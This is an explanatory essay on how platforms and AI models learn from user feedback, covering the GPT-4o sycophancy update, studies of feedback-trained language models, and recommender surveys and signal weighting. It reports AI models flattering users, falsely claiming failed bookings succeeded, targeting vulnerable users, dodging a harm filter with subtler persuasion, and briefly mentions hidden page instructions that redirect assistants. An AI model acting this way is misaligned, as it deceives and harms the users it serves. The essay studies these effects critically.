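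OpenAI says thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer more agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A person who asks whether to leave her job may give an enthusiastic "yes" a thumbs-up within seconds, long before she finds out whether the advice was good.

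The tests before release failed to stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response. A model that has learned to please raters will do well in a test of whether users are pleased, just as content that leaves people wanting more will do well if a site tests it by measuring session length.

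OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Both accounts come from the company responsible, and the longer one calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI gives no figures for how much each change contributed. The case is good evidence that ratings can push a model toward flattery without anyone wanting it, but weak evidence that ratings alone were enough to cause it.

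### Training on simulated approval

Some months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested how far such training could change a model's behavior. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and trained it over repeated rounds on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. The four settings involved users who wanted encouragement for harmful habits, users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, political questions, and help with booking travel.

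Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four tasks. In the booking task, the booking software returned an error, and users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This directly exploits partial attention, because the user rates the answer without being able to see whether she has a ticket.

Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users reward good advice. In the setting with harmful habits, 98% of users did so, and only 2% rewarded encouragement of the habit. The model learned to identify the 2% from what users revealed about themselves, and encouraged only them. Tailoring its advice this way earned more reward, because good advice for everyone would please 980 of every 1,000 users, while tailored advice would please all 1,000. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests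 for sycophancy and toxicity, since a model that misbehaves only with a few vulnerable people looks normal on average.

Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, harm fell in several settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying and learned a subtler tactic, talking users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Mixing in safety data had little effect on harmful encouragement, even when it made up three quarters of the training material.

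The study's obvious weakness is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated ratings to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of the settings unrealistic. They also gave the vulnerable 2% of simulated users character traits that implied gullibility, although they report that the result held without such hints. The models are small and old, although larger ones of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. OpenAI's experience makes it more believable that the general mechanism operates with real people, but its account describes flattery of users in general and contains no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users.

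### Models that compete for an audience

Williams and colleagues studied a single model seeking approval, and El and Zou (2025) added competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. For each of 1,024 news articles, a language model wrote two social media posts. Twenty simulated users with different life stories, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read both posts and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the posts that the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the users' comments. They repeated the procedure with sales pitches for electronics and campaign statements for political candidates. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

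They tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on new material and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. These are the results for the second version of the training:

| Task and model | Wins against its untrained version | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
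| Campaign, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

In their summary, El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. This figure comes from the first row, where about 49 of 1,024 posts contained false content after training, up from about 17. For Llama, the number fell from about 80 to 57. Some of the errors were minor. In one, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had reported at least 78.

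The results also depend on who is judging. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated users described only by age, income and similar facts. Populist language and misleading sales claims still increased on average, but false content in campaign statements did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The evidence that competition makes models exaggerate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them invent facts.

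The false claims can explain only a small part of the models' success. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of their contests, but only 2.6% of the pitches were misleading. If every misleading pitch had won and the rest had won half the time, the win rate would have been 51.3%. For Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5% of the time, the same calculation gives at most 52.4%. Unless GPT-4o missed many of the false claims, most of the extra wins came from something else, such as livelier writing, and the falsehoods look more like a by-product of the training than the main thing the audience rewarded.

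The simulated users saw only the two messages and couldn't check them, so an invented detail could make a post more vivid at no risk. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can look things up, might penalise fabrication. That would help only to the extent that people check, and readers who are half paying attention often don't.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained version of Llama and one by the untrained version. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same as the 55.9% among simulated customers. The effect of training on simulated customers therefore carried over to real people, at least for one model and one kind of product.

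### Writing for an AI reader

The same experiment can also be read as a test of how producers might write for machines. When someone asks an AI assistant to choose a phone case or summarise the news, the producer has to persuade the assistant before reaching the person. El and Zou point out that their simulated customers were language models reading sales pitches, so the simulation closely resembles this kind of market. On this reading, the sales results show that sellers won more often with slightly more misleading pitches.

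An assistant can read an entire article in a moment, so a headline that misrepresents the text should be less likely to mislead it than a hurried human reader. But its information about a product usually comes only from what others have written. One of the trained models advertised a watch case in "soft and flexible silicone", although silicone wasn't in the description it was given. A customer would find out whether the case was silicone when she opened the parcel, but the assistant that chose it might never get that information unless she provided it.

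El and Zou note that a simulated audience may favour text written in its own style, and they cite research showing that language models recognise and prefer their own output. A seller could then do better by having a similar model rewrite his description, without improving the product or adding any false claim. A page can also contain instructions for the assistant that a human visitor would never notice, and an assistant that follows them serves the producer instead of its user.

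The user then pays partial attention to the assistant instead of the items. She sees one recommendation or a three-sentence summary, and she would have to repeat the search herself to find out what the assistant left out. The platform can infer little from her acceptance about how she would have ranked the alternatives. If the platform also counts the assistant's visits as engagement, its recommender will learn what assistants choose, and a style they tend to choose could gain exposure in the same way as the misleading thumbnails.

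El and Zou's experiment is a narrow test of this problem. It covered one category of goods, and the buyers were copies of one model choosing between two pitches, without a budget, reviews or the chance to search elsewhere. A real assistant that compares several sources might detect that the silicone claim was invented, or it might find the same claim copied across ten sites and treat it as confirmed.

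Spam filters are an encouraging precedent. Senders of junk mail have long had to write for an automated reader, yet Gamba and colleagues report that the quality of people's inboxes improved substantially over time. However, people can recognise junk mail at a glance and mark it. It is much harder to notice that an assistant overlooked a better phone case, so users are less likely to make the corrections the assistant would need to learn from its mistakes.

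## How can users tell a platform what they want?

To correct a recommender, users have to tell it what it got wrong, which is hard to do through ordinary engagement. If someone watches a clip to the end, for example, the platform can't tell from that alone whether she regrets watching it. Platforms therefore also offer surveys, lists of interests and buttons such as "not interested". Some users also deliberately like or skip things to change what they see next.

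### Surveys and predicted answers

A survey answer gives one person's opinion of one item, but a platform needs a score for every item it might show to every user. For *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer, two researchers who had helped to write up a workshop with staff of several large platforms. Stray explains that the companies get these scores by training a model on the survey answers they have and using it to predict what each user would say about an item. They use the same technology to predict clicks. If most woodworkers who answered a survey about a chisel-sharpening video were satisfied with it, the platform can recommend the video to another woodworker who has never answered a survey.

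*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of the screen, and the user can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without stopping the video. Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of video views and users respond less than 2% of the time, so it gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

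If the company simply added these answers to its training data, the far more numerous clicks and viewing times would swamp them. Li and colleagues therefore give the answers a small part of the model to themselves, which the behavioural data can't overwrite. This part learns from pairs of videos. If a user was satisfied with video i and dissatisfied with video j, training adjusts their scores to raise

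P(i ranks above j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where s is a video's predicted satisfaction score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A further step in training pushes the main ranking model toward the same order. The platform then ranks videos by the main model's score alone, so the survey affects the feed only through what the main model has learned from it.

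Kuaishou tested the system for seven days in two parts of its service, against the ranking model it was already using:

| Measure | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Viewing time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Likes | +0.50% | +0.24% |
| Shares | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.04% | +0.04% |

The gains are small, but satisfaction and engagement rose together, so the company didn't have to give up viewing time to get better survey answers. Because the two didn't conflict, the test provides little evidence about whether surveys can correct the mistakes that come from relying on engagement. Testing that would require a case in which they do conflict, and a period long enough for regret about time spent watching to affect whether people come back.

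The survey answers may also not account for all of the improvement. The new system had components that the old one lacked, and these might have improved the ranking on their own. A cleaner test would have given both groups the new system but trained one group's version on shuffled survey answers.

Li and colleagues compared the answers with behaviour and found that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with the others. This is somewhat reassuring, because answers unrelated to behaviour would probably be careless taps. But the survey is needed only because the two sometimes disagree, and its most useful answers come from people who watched to the end and then tapped "dissatisfied".

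Behavioural signals can also conflict. A video might rank first among the candidates for predicted viewing time and last for predicted likes. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another study from Kuaishou, gives such videos more weight in training, because videos on which all the signals agree are already easy to rank. The study reports that the resulting order agrees better with the questionnaires. Platforms can therefore use surveys to check a ranking as well as to train one.

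### Who answers, and which question

People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people are asked about a video, and 800 are satisfied with it and 200 are dissatisfied. If 1% of the satisfied viewers and 4% of the dissatisfied ones respond, the platform receives eight answers of each kind and concludes that half the audience disliked the video.

The usual correction weights each answer by one divided by the probability that such a person responds. In the example, each satisfied answer would count as 100 and each dissatisfied one as 25, which restores the true totals of 800 and 200. But the platform has to know those probabilities. It can find out how often young people or heavy users respond, because it knows who they are, but not how often dissatisfied people do, because it doesn't know which of the people who didn't respond were dissatisfied.

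The timing of the question also excludes some people. Kuaishou's question appears only after a user has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. This ensures that she has seen enough to have an opinion, but someone who abandons a misleading video after three seconds usually won't see the question.

The wording of the question matters even more, because the model learns to predict answers to that exact question. Stray's examples include whether users want more or fewer posts like this one, whether a YouTube video was informative, funny or misleading, and whether a Facebook post was good for the world. Someone who has just watched a careful report on a plane crash might say that he was satisfied with it and that it was good for the world, but that he doesn't want more videos like it. A platform that asked whether he was satisfied, or whether the video was good for the world,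 would show him more videos about plane crashes, and one that asked whether he wanted more would show him fewer.

Li and colleagues asked about satisfaction because it captures the user's experience in the moment, whereas questions about interests capture longer-lasting tastes. Someone who wants the user's considered judgement might prefer to ask the next morning, when she may have forgotten the video but will know whether she regrets how she spent the evening.

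Choosing a survey question is much like choosing how much weight to give a reply or a like, and it can have side effects. In the Twitter audit, ranking by what users said they wanted made their political feeds more one-sided. Producers can also learn to ask for good survey answers, as they already ask for likes.

### Forecasts of one's own ratings

A platform can also ask people about items they haven't seen yet. One objection is that people often misjudge what they will enjoy, and the platform already has data on millions of users. In an experiment by Gilbert and others, people predicted their reaction to an event more accurately from a stranger's reaction than from information about the event itself. A recommender uses the same kind of evidence from far more people.

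In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this on MovieLens, a non-commercial site where members rate films and get recommendations. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site's homepage asked members how many stars they expected to give films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, from 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day after guessing. The researchers compared these guesses with the site's own predictions and with those of three models they trained themselves.

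The table shows how well each forecast did. The last column gives the share of film pairs that the forecast put in the right order, counting only pairs that the same member later rated differently.

| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Model using the member's ratings of similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
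| Model using lists of numbers for users and films | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

To explain this result, Chen and colleagues divide a rating into four parts:

rating = the film's general appeal + the member's generosity + personal match + chance

The chance part includes influences such as the member's mood and company, which nobody can forecast. With enough data, a recommender can estimate the film's appeal and the member's generosity very well, but it can estimate the personal match only as far as her past ratings reveal it. The member may know more, such as that the trailer didn't interest her, or that she loves the director's other films but never rated them. When Chen and colleagues removed the film's appeal and the member's generosity from both ratings and forecasts, the member's guess still had a correlation of 0.63 with what remained, compared with 0.47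 for the best model.

The two sources work best together. Adding the member's guess to all the data the models already used reduced the average squared error by 26%. The member's earlier guesses about other films were no substitute for a guess about the film in question, so a platform can't ask a few questions when someone joins and rely on the answers from then on.

The members' advantage is smaller for ranking, which is a recommender's main task. They clearly ranked films better than MovieLens did, but their lead over the three trained models could be due to chance, since only 77 members had rated two films differently. On older films with many ratings, the models did as well as the members or better. Much of the members' lead over MovieLens reflects the weakness of that system. Ranking films by their average rating would have ordered 62% of the pairs correctly.

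The 551 cases are also only 2% of members' guesses. Members never rated most of the films they guessed about, and they probably chose to watch the ones they did rate because they expected to like them. A guess might also influence the later rating if people like to be consistent. Chen and colleagues checked this with 238 guesses about films that members had rated at least a month earlier but reported as unseen. These guesses couldn't have influenced the earlier ratings, yet the correlation between them was 0.67. However, some of those members may have half-remembered what they thought of the film.

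Members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts. A ten-second question may still be worthwhile before a two-hour film, but not before a fifteen-second clip. A forecast made before viewing also depends on what the producer chooses to show in advance, so misleading video thumbnails could make people's forecasts as wrong as their clicks.

### Declared interests

Declaring interest in a few topics takes a user less time than forecasting every item. News apps often let readers declare topics, but researchers have given this little attention. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe a live service they built that emails subscribers a personal selection of Associated Press articles. New subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale. Higley and colleagues looked for news recommendation research that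 used such declarations as signals and found none.

Higley and colleagues also found no simple way to combine readers' stated interests with their clicks. Suppose a subscriber says she is very interested in science and not at all in sport, but clicks on more sport than science. Researchers usually judge a recommender by how well it predicts past clicks, and by that standard the best system would ignore what she said. The team eventually scored articles separately by topic and by clicks, merged the two lists, and checked the results largely by reading them. They also worry that following readers' wishes too closely could leave out news that readers ought to see.

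*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes a Meta system that shows Instagram users a list of their apparent interests and lets them edit it. A language model proposes interests from a user's recent activity, and the system drops those without enough support in her history. She can then add "painting" or remove "reality TV", and her edits override anything the system infers later.

These lists offer a direct test of how well viewing reveals interests. When 393 users reviewed 7,261 entries, they called about 88.5% of them accurate. For 41% of the entries they rejected, users said they had viewed such content without being interested in it, and for another 29% they said the interest had passed. So about 5% of all entries were things people had watched but didn't care about. That error rate is low, but listing people's interests is a fairly easy task because it doesn't require knowing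 how much time they want to spend on each one. Someone may agree that he is interested in celebrity gossip and still wish he spent less time on it.

A declared interest is most informative when the user has no relevant history, but the ordinary ranking then has no data that favours matching videos. If she has never watched a painting video, the platform will predict little engagement with one. Instagram therefore searches specifically for matching videos, raises their scores for a while and reserves some of the top places for them. On average, users received a matching video the same day for 80% of the interests they added. In a randomised experiment, turning off all these measures lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. The search accounted for 13.7 points, the reserved places for 11.1 and the higher scores for 8.7.

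These results show that editing the list changes what people see. Whether they are better off for it is harder to tell.

### More likes but less viewing time

Guo and colleagues compared two sets of videos on Instagram Reels, the app's short-video feed, among people who had declared at least one interest:

| | Matched a declared interest | Other recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 11.55% | 9.90% |
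| Positive taps on feedback controls per negative tap | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 points higher | |
| Viewing time per video shown | 10% lower | |

The likes and feedback controls suggest that people preferred the matched videos, while the skips and viewing time suggest the opposite, so a platform has to decide how much weight to give each signal. If the other videos hold people for ten seconds on average (an invented figure), a matched video brings 0.0165 more likes and one second less viewing. The matched videos then score higher only if a like is worth more than about 61 seconds of viewing. A platform that values a like at 30 seconds would conclude that following people's declared wishes makes their feed worse.

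The pattern has several plausible explanations, each with different implications for what the platform should do. The matched videos may be just as valuable but less likely to keep people watching, in which case the lost viewing time is a benefit. They may include more poor matches, which people skip, along with some excellent ones, which they like. Or they may be shorter.

The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because Instagram didn't choose the two sets of videos at random, which is why Guo and colleagues call it descriptive. The videos in the two sets may also differ in length, subject and place in the feed, and they may reach different people. For example, suppose Ann likes 20% of the videos she sees and Ben likes 5%, whether or not the videos match their interests. Ann sees 60 matched videos and 40 others, while Ben sees 40 matched and 60 others. Together they like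 14% of the matched videos and 11% of the others, although neither of them prefers matched videos.

The choice of comparison also matters. Guo and colleagues compared the matched videos with videos that people had watched after searching on Instagram. People liked the matched videos at nearly twice the rate and watched them for 26% longer. The matched videos therefore look worse on viewing time than ordinary recommendations but better than search results.

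Instagram could test whether showing people more videos that match their declared interests makes them more satisfied and more likely to keep using the app. It could show more of these videos to a random half of the people who have declared interests, then later compare satisfaction and continued use between the two halves. Guo and colleagues ran randomised experiments, but these mainly measured whether matching videos reached people.

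### Clicks as messages

People who had just asked for painting videos might also have given the extra likes to confirm that these were the videos they meant. If so, their likes would reflect what they wanted to see next as well as what they had enjoyed.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people act this way. They call a user naive if she does whatever she enjoys most at the moment, and strategic if she also considers how her actions will affect later recommendations. Only a strategic user's behaviour depends on how she thinks the algorithm works, so the researchers looked for strategic behaviour by changing what people believed about an algorithm while keeping the content the same.

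Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. The songs were chosen at random, regardless of what people did. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others thought the study was about the general public's tastes. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing.

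Cen and colleagues told one group of people that likes and dislikes mattered and another that listening time mattered. The first group used the like and dislike buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for the second. The groups differed only in what they had been told, but an analyst who saw only the records might conclude that the first group had much stronger opinions about music.

Expecting recommendations also led participants to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more within five seconds, and spend roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the algorithm faster. Likes also rose and viewing time fell for the matched videos on Instagram. That doesn't show that the cause was the same, but it makes a strategic explanation more plausible.

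One objection is that participants were doing what they thought the researchers wanted, since telling people that likes count is close to asking for likes. Cen and colleagues reply that people who were told about listening time used the buttons less than people who were told nothing, although neither group had been told about the buttons. People who expected recommendations also made more use of controls that the instructions never mentioned. This is a good answer, but the study took place in short sessions in which people were paying attention to the player, and someone scrolling in bed may be much less calculating.

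In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they did such things on real platforms. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. Some ignored things they liked because they feared being shown too much of them.

When users click strategically, they are choosing what to watch now and also trying to influence what they are shown later. The platform records only the click, which combines both motives. Suppose a woman would get 1 unit of enjoyment from a cat video, but expects that watching it will bring three more, each replacing something she would enjoy by 0.5 units more. Watching would leave her 0.5 units worse off, so she scrolls past. Her decision reflects a real preference about her feed, but not a dislike of cat videos.

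Such messages also depend on what users think the platform will do with them. If a platform announced that it would stop using likes, people would probably press the button less, even if their tastes stayed the same. Data from before the announcement would then predict later behaviour poorly. Many users also misunderstand how the algorithm works, so they may send messages that the platform misreads.

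### How long a user must hold back

The listener who wants calm music while she works keeps getting songs by a favourite singer. Refusing them benefits her only if she plans far enough ahead, and Shirali calculates how far that is.

Suppose a calm song is worth 10 to her while she works and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. She values each later song at a fraction γ of the one before it. If she accepts the singer's songs, she gets 8 each time. If she refuses the first one, she gets nothing for that turn and, in the simplest case, calm music from then on. Refusing is better if 10γ is more than 8, so γ has to be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of songs she takes into account:

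horizon > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

In this example, her horizon has to be longer than 5 songs. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, her horizon would have to be longer than 20 songs, though she would also have less to gain. The formula applies when listeners like her are too rare for occasional refusals to work.

Real platforms probably need more than one refusal. If the listener had to refuse five songs before the calm music started, the same reasoning gives a horizon of about 23 songs, so someone who opens the app for ten minutes has little reason to refuse any.

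Shirali shows that a small extra signal helps, such as a button that only tells the platform the listener isn't interested. Pressing it is a nuisance, but she no longer has to refuse all of the singer's songs to show her preference. If those songs keep her listening four times as long as calm ones, she can accept almost a quarter of them. With a nuisance worth 0.5 per press, the horizon she needs falls from 5 songs to 4.25. The calculation assumes that the platform already knows how each type of listener behaves. It also leaves out the musicians, who might respond by making songs in the singer's style even harder to turn off.

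### Buttons and the right to an unprofiled feed

Most platforms already have such buttons, but Stray told Hendrix that only 1% or 2% of people on a platform use its controls. The rest get the platform's default. The response rates at Kuaishou and MovieLens are similar, although they are percentages of questions rather than of users.

Where a platform puts a control affects how much people use it. Facebook and Instagram put a small X on each post, and clicking it removes the post and signals that the user didn't want it. Stray says people use the X considerably more than other controls, and that their clicks closely match what they would say in a survey. The X is therefore an easy substitute for asking them. But a platform can't assume that users like the posts they leave in place, because most people who dislike a post will still scroll past it.

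Users also have less reason to press a button if it does little. Instagram's existing filter let through some topics that people had removed from their lists of interests. Guo and colleagues tested a stronger filter, and those topics came back on the same day 11.8% less often than with the existing one. It is hard to decide what counts as the same topic, because someone who removes "reality TV" may or may not want to see an interview with a reality TV star.

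Controls may become easier to use now that software can interpret ordinary language. In 2024 Stray expected that people would soon be able to tell an app to show fewer videos about trains. Instagram already lets users type their own interests into an editable list. Users no longer have to search through menus this way, but they still have to notice what is wrong with their feed and care enough to say so.

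In the European Union, users of the largest platforms also have a legal right to opt out of recommendations based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. The Digital Services Act requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed.

When people use such an option, the platform learns something it might not learn from their engagement. On X, people who had chosen the chronological feed became more active when researchers switched them to the algorithmic one. They may have chosen the chronological feed because it kept them less active, but a platform looking only at their engagement would have concluded that they had made the wrong choice.

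If the option attracts as few people as other controls do, it will protect those people but give producers little reason to change. A feed without profiling can still use engagement data. For example, a platform could rank posts by total clicks from everyone in the country, and misleading headlines might do as well as before.

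## Which inference methods hold up once producers adapt to them?

Suppose a platform finds that users engage with 40% of a site's stories. Write a for the share of stories they look at properly, w for the share they want once they have looked, and h for the share they engage with out of habit when they haven't looked. Their engagement rate is a × w + (1 − a) × h, and at least two sets of numbers fit:

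| Users | Engagement rate |
|---|---|
| Look at everything and want 40% of it | 1.0 × 0.4 + 0.0 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Look at half and want none of it | 0.5 × 0.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |

The first group gets what it wants, while the second would be better off without the site. With a billion more clicks, the platform could measure the 40% more precisely but still couldn't tell the groups apart. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. Adding likes or shares doesn't necessarily fix it, because each new signal reflects its own unknown mixture of wanting and habit.

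The platform therefore needs either an extra assumption or a different kind of data. A method that relies on an assumption fails when a producer finds something that makes the assumption false. The producer can do this without understanding the method's mathematics, perhaps by trial and error.

### Value as a hidden cause

Platforms usually decide by hand how much weight to give a click or a reply. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, propose estimating these weights from data. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no property of each recommendation that makes users' actions more or less likely. They choose as an anchor one action whose relation to value they are prepared to assume. On Twitter, they use the "See less often" button and assume that nobody presses it on something they value.

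In a simplified example of how the anchor works, with invented numbers, Twitter's algorithm chooses 1,000 notifications and users value half of them.

1. **Opening.** Twitter also sends some notifications at random, and Milli and colleagues assume that users value none of these. If people open 10% of the random notifications and 25% of the algorithm's, they must open 40% of those they value. The 250 opened notifications therefore include 200 valued ones and 50 others.
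2. **Complaining.** Users press "See less often" on 10 of the opened notifications. By assumption, all 10 are among the 50 they didn't value, so they complain about 20% of those.
3. **Judging another action.** Users reply to 40 of the opened notifications and complain about one of these. At a complaint rate of 20%, one complaint implies about five notifications they didn't value. A reply therefore indicates value 35 times out of 40, or 88% of the time.

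Milli and colleagues fitted a fuller version of the model to three days of data on Twitter's automatically chosen notifications. They estimated the probability that a user valued a notification as 65% if she clicked on it, 77% if she watched its video, 84% if she followed its link and 93% if she replied.

These figures depend heavily on assumptions about how the actions are related. For example, users often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. When the researchers left this link out of the model, the estimates fell to 57% for a reply and 32% for a click. They preferred the fuller version partly because its results looked sensible, which is a reasonable check but can't detect errors that produce sensible-looking results.

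The method can cope with some adaptation. If producers start using misleading headlines, complaints after clicks will rise, and the next round of fitting will give clicks less weight. Producers can still defeat it by reducing complaints without increasing value. Suppose people who fall for a hoax complain only 5% of the time, because most never find out. One complaint among 40 replies then implies 20 notifications that users didn't value, but the platform still infers five.

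Anger could cause the same error, since someone who replies to an infuriating post may want to keep arguing. There is reason to doubt the 93%, because replies on X were later found to match users' values much less well than likes did. Milli and colleagues used live Twitter data but report no experiment that used the estimates to rank anything. They recommend comparing such estimates with survey answers, and revising the estimates if more users complain or leave once the platform starts ranking by them.

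### Weighting signals by retention

A platform can avoid deciding what value is by asking which signals predict that users will keep coming back. Suppose it has two scores for each item, predicted engagement and a quality score, such as how well the headline matches the text. It puts both scores and the item's effect on retention on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best linear prediction of the effect on retention is then:

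predicted retention = (ρₑ − γρ_q)/(1 − γ²) × engagement + (ρ_q − γρₑ)/(1 − γ²) × quality

Here ρₑ is the correlation between engagement and retention, ρ_q the one between quality and retention, and γ the one between engagement and quality. With invented correlations of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, the weights are:

- engagement: (0.3 + 0.08)/0.84 ≈ 0.45
- quality: (0.2 + 0.12)/0.84 ≈ 0.38

Both weights are larger than the corresponding correlations with retention because the most engaging items tend to be of low quality, which hides part of the benefit of both engagement and quality. The combined score has a correlation of 0.46 with retention, compared with 0.30 for engagement alone. An item that is one standard deviation above average in engagement and one below in quality scores only 0.07, so the platform would treat it as hardly better than an average item.

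The platform has to learn the correlations from experiments on rankings. If ranking by engagement keeps more users than an unranked feed, ρₑ is positive. If adding a little weight on quality keeps even more, the weight on quality should be positive too. Platforms do much of this by trial and error on live feeds, and may not write down the formula.

The platform measured these correlations on the items producers were making at the time. Suppose producers learn to satisfy the quality score without making better items, for example by writing accurate headlines for articles that are as worthless as before. The score's correlations with retention and engagement would then drop to zero. If the platform kept its old weights, the correlation between its combined score and retention would fall to 0.23, and it would do better using engagement alone. So the platform has to keep repeating its experiments,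 which each take weeks or months.

### When users come back

A platform can learn more from return visits by looking at when they happen. If impulses fade faster than the effect of a useful session, as Agarwal and colleagues assume, the timing helps separate impulsive from valued use.

For example, suppose the effect of impulse on visits halves every six hours and the effect of value halves every week. Two sessions could raise a user's visits per day by the same amount at first (the numbers are invented):

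| Extra visits per day | Immediately | After a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merely tempting session | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Useful session | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

A platform that counted visits in the first hour would rate the sessions equally, but one that waited a day could easily tell them apart. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* uses a related rule, in which a user visits more often when what she gets from the content exceeds a fixed threshold and less often when it doesn't. If the content regularly falls short, she eventually leaves. Both methods are mathematical proposals for how to interpret visits.

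A producer could defeat methods that infer value from return visits by creating a temptation that lasts more than a few hours. If he ends every video on a cliffhanger and promises the answer tomorrow, viewers will return a day later whether or not they valued the video. An app that rewards daily visits has the same effect. The platform would classify these visits as valued because it assumes that impulses fade within hours.

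Return visits are also hard to attribute to individual producers. If a session contains 50 clips and the user comes back because of three of them, the producers of the other 47 also get credit unless the platform has data from many sessions with different mixes of clips. A producer of worthless clips can do well for a long time if the platform often shows those clips next to good ones.

### Weights that allow for noise and gaming

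Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, include producers' responses in their model from the start. Two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed, and one of them has the better item. The platform adds up its predictions of several actions, such as clicking and liking, with a weight on each. Three properties of an action matter:

- its faithfulness, which is how much higher the platform expects its prediction to be for the better item than for the worse one
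- its noise, the variance of the error in the platform's prediction
- how costly it is for producers to game

The user does best if each action's weight is proportional to its faithfulness divided by its noise. Suppose likes have a faithfulness of 2 and a noise of 4, while clicks have a faithfulness of 1 and a noise of 1. Likes then get a weight of 0.5 and clicks a weight of 1. The better item comes first 84% of the time with these weights, 80% if the platform weights the actions by faithfulness alone, and 76% if it uses only one of the two actions. The best weight for a less faithful action can be higher because the platform can predict that action more accurately.

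The cost of gaming doesn't appear in this formula. In the model, both producers gain equally from a slightly higher score and face the same costs, so they put the same effort into gaming. If their scores would be 5 and 3 without gaming and each adds 1, the scores become 6 and 4 and the order stays the same. The effort is wasted, so producers would be better off if the platform relied on actions that are hard to game. They also have less reason to game when predictions are extremely noisy, because luck then decides the order, or extremely accurate, because a little extra effort rarely changes who wins.

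The cancellation depends on strong assumptions. If the maker of the worse item can game the signal more easily, he may add 4 while his rival adds 1, and his item will rank first by 7 to 6. The model also fixes each item's value, so a misleading title harms the user only through its effect on the ranking. In the quality-and-gaming game, by contrast, gaming lowers user value directly. The formula suggests that noise matters even without adaptation, but it doesn't show that platforms can ignore how easy a signal is to game.

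Milli and colleagues tested the weights on past data on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. For each month of 2017, they estimated weights for six reactions and used them to rank the next month's most viewed links. They used the "love" reaction as their standard of value and judged the other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. The resulting ranking produced more value by that standard than ranking by faithfulness alone or by Facebook's own weights. It also contained less misinformation and more links to high-quality sites.

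The last two results are the most informative, because the formula wasn't designed to produce them. However, the test didn't use a live feed, and the links' publishers had no chance to respond to the new weights. If Facebook had adopted those weights, a publisher could have added a picture of a puppy to each article and asked readers for heart reactions.

### Making misleading headlines unprofitable

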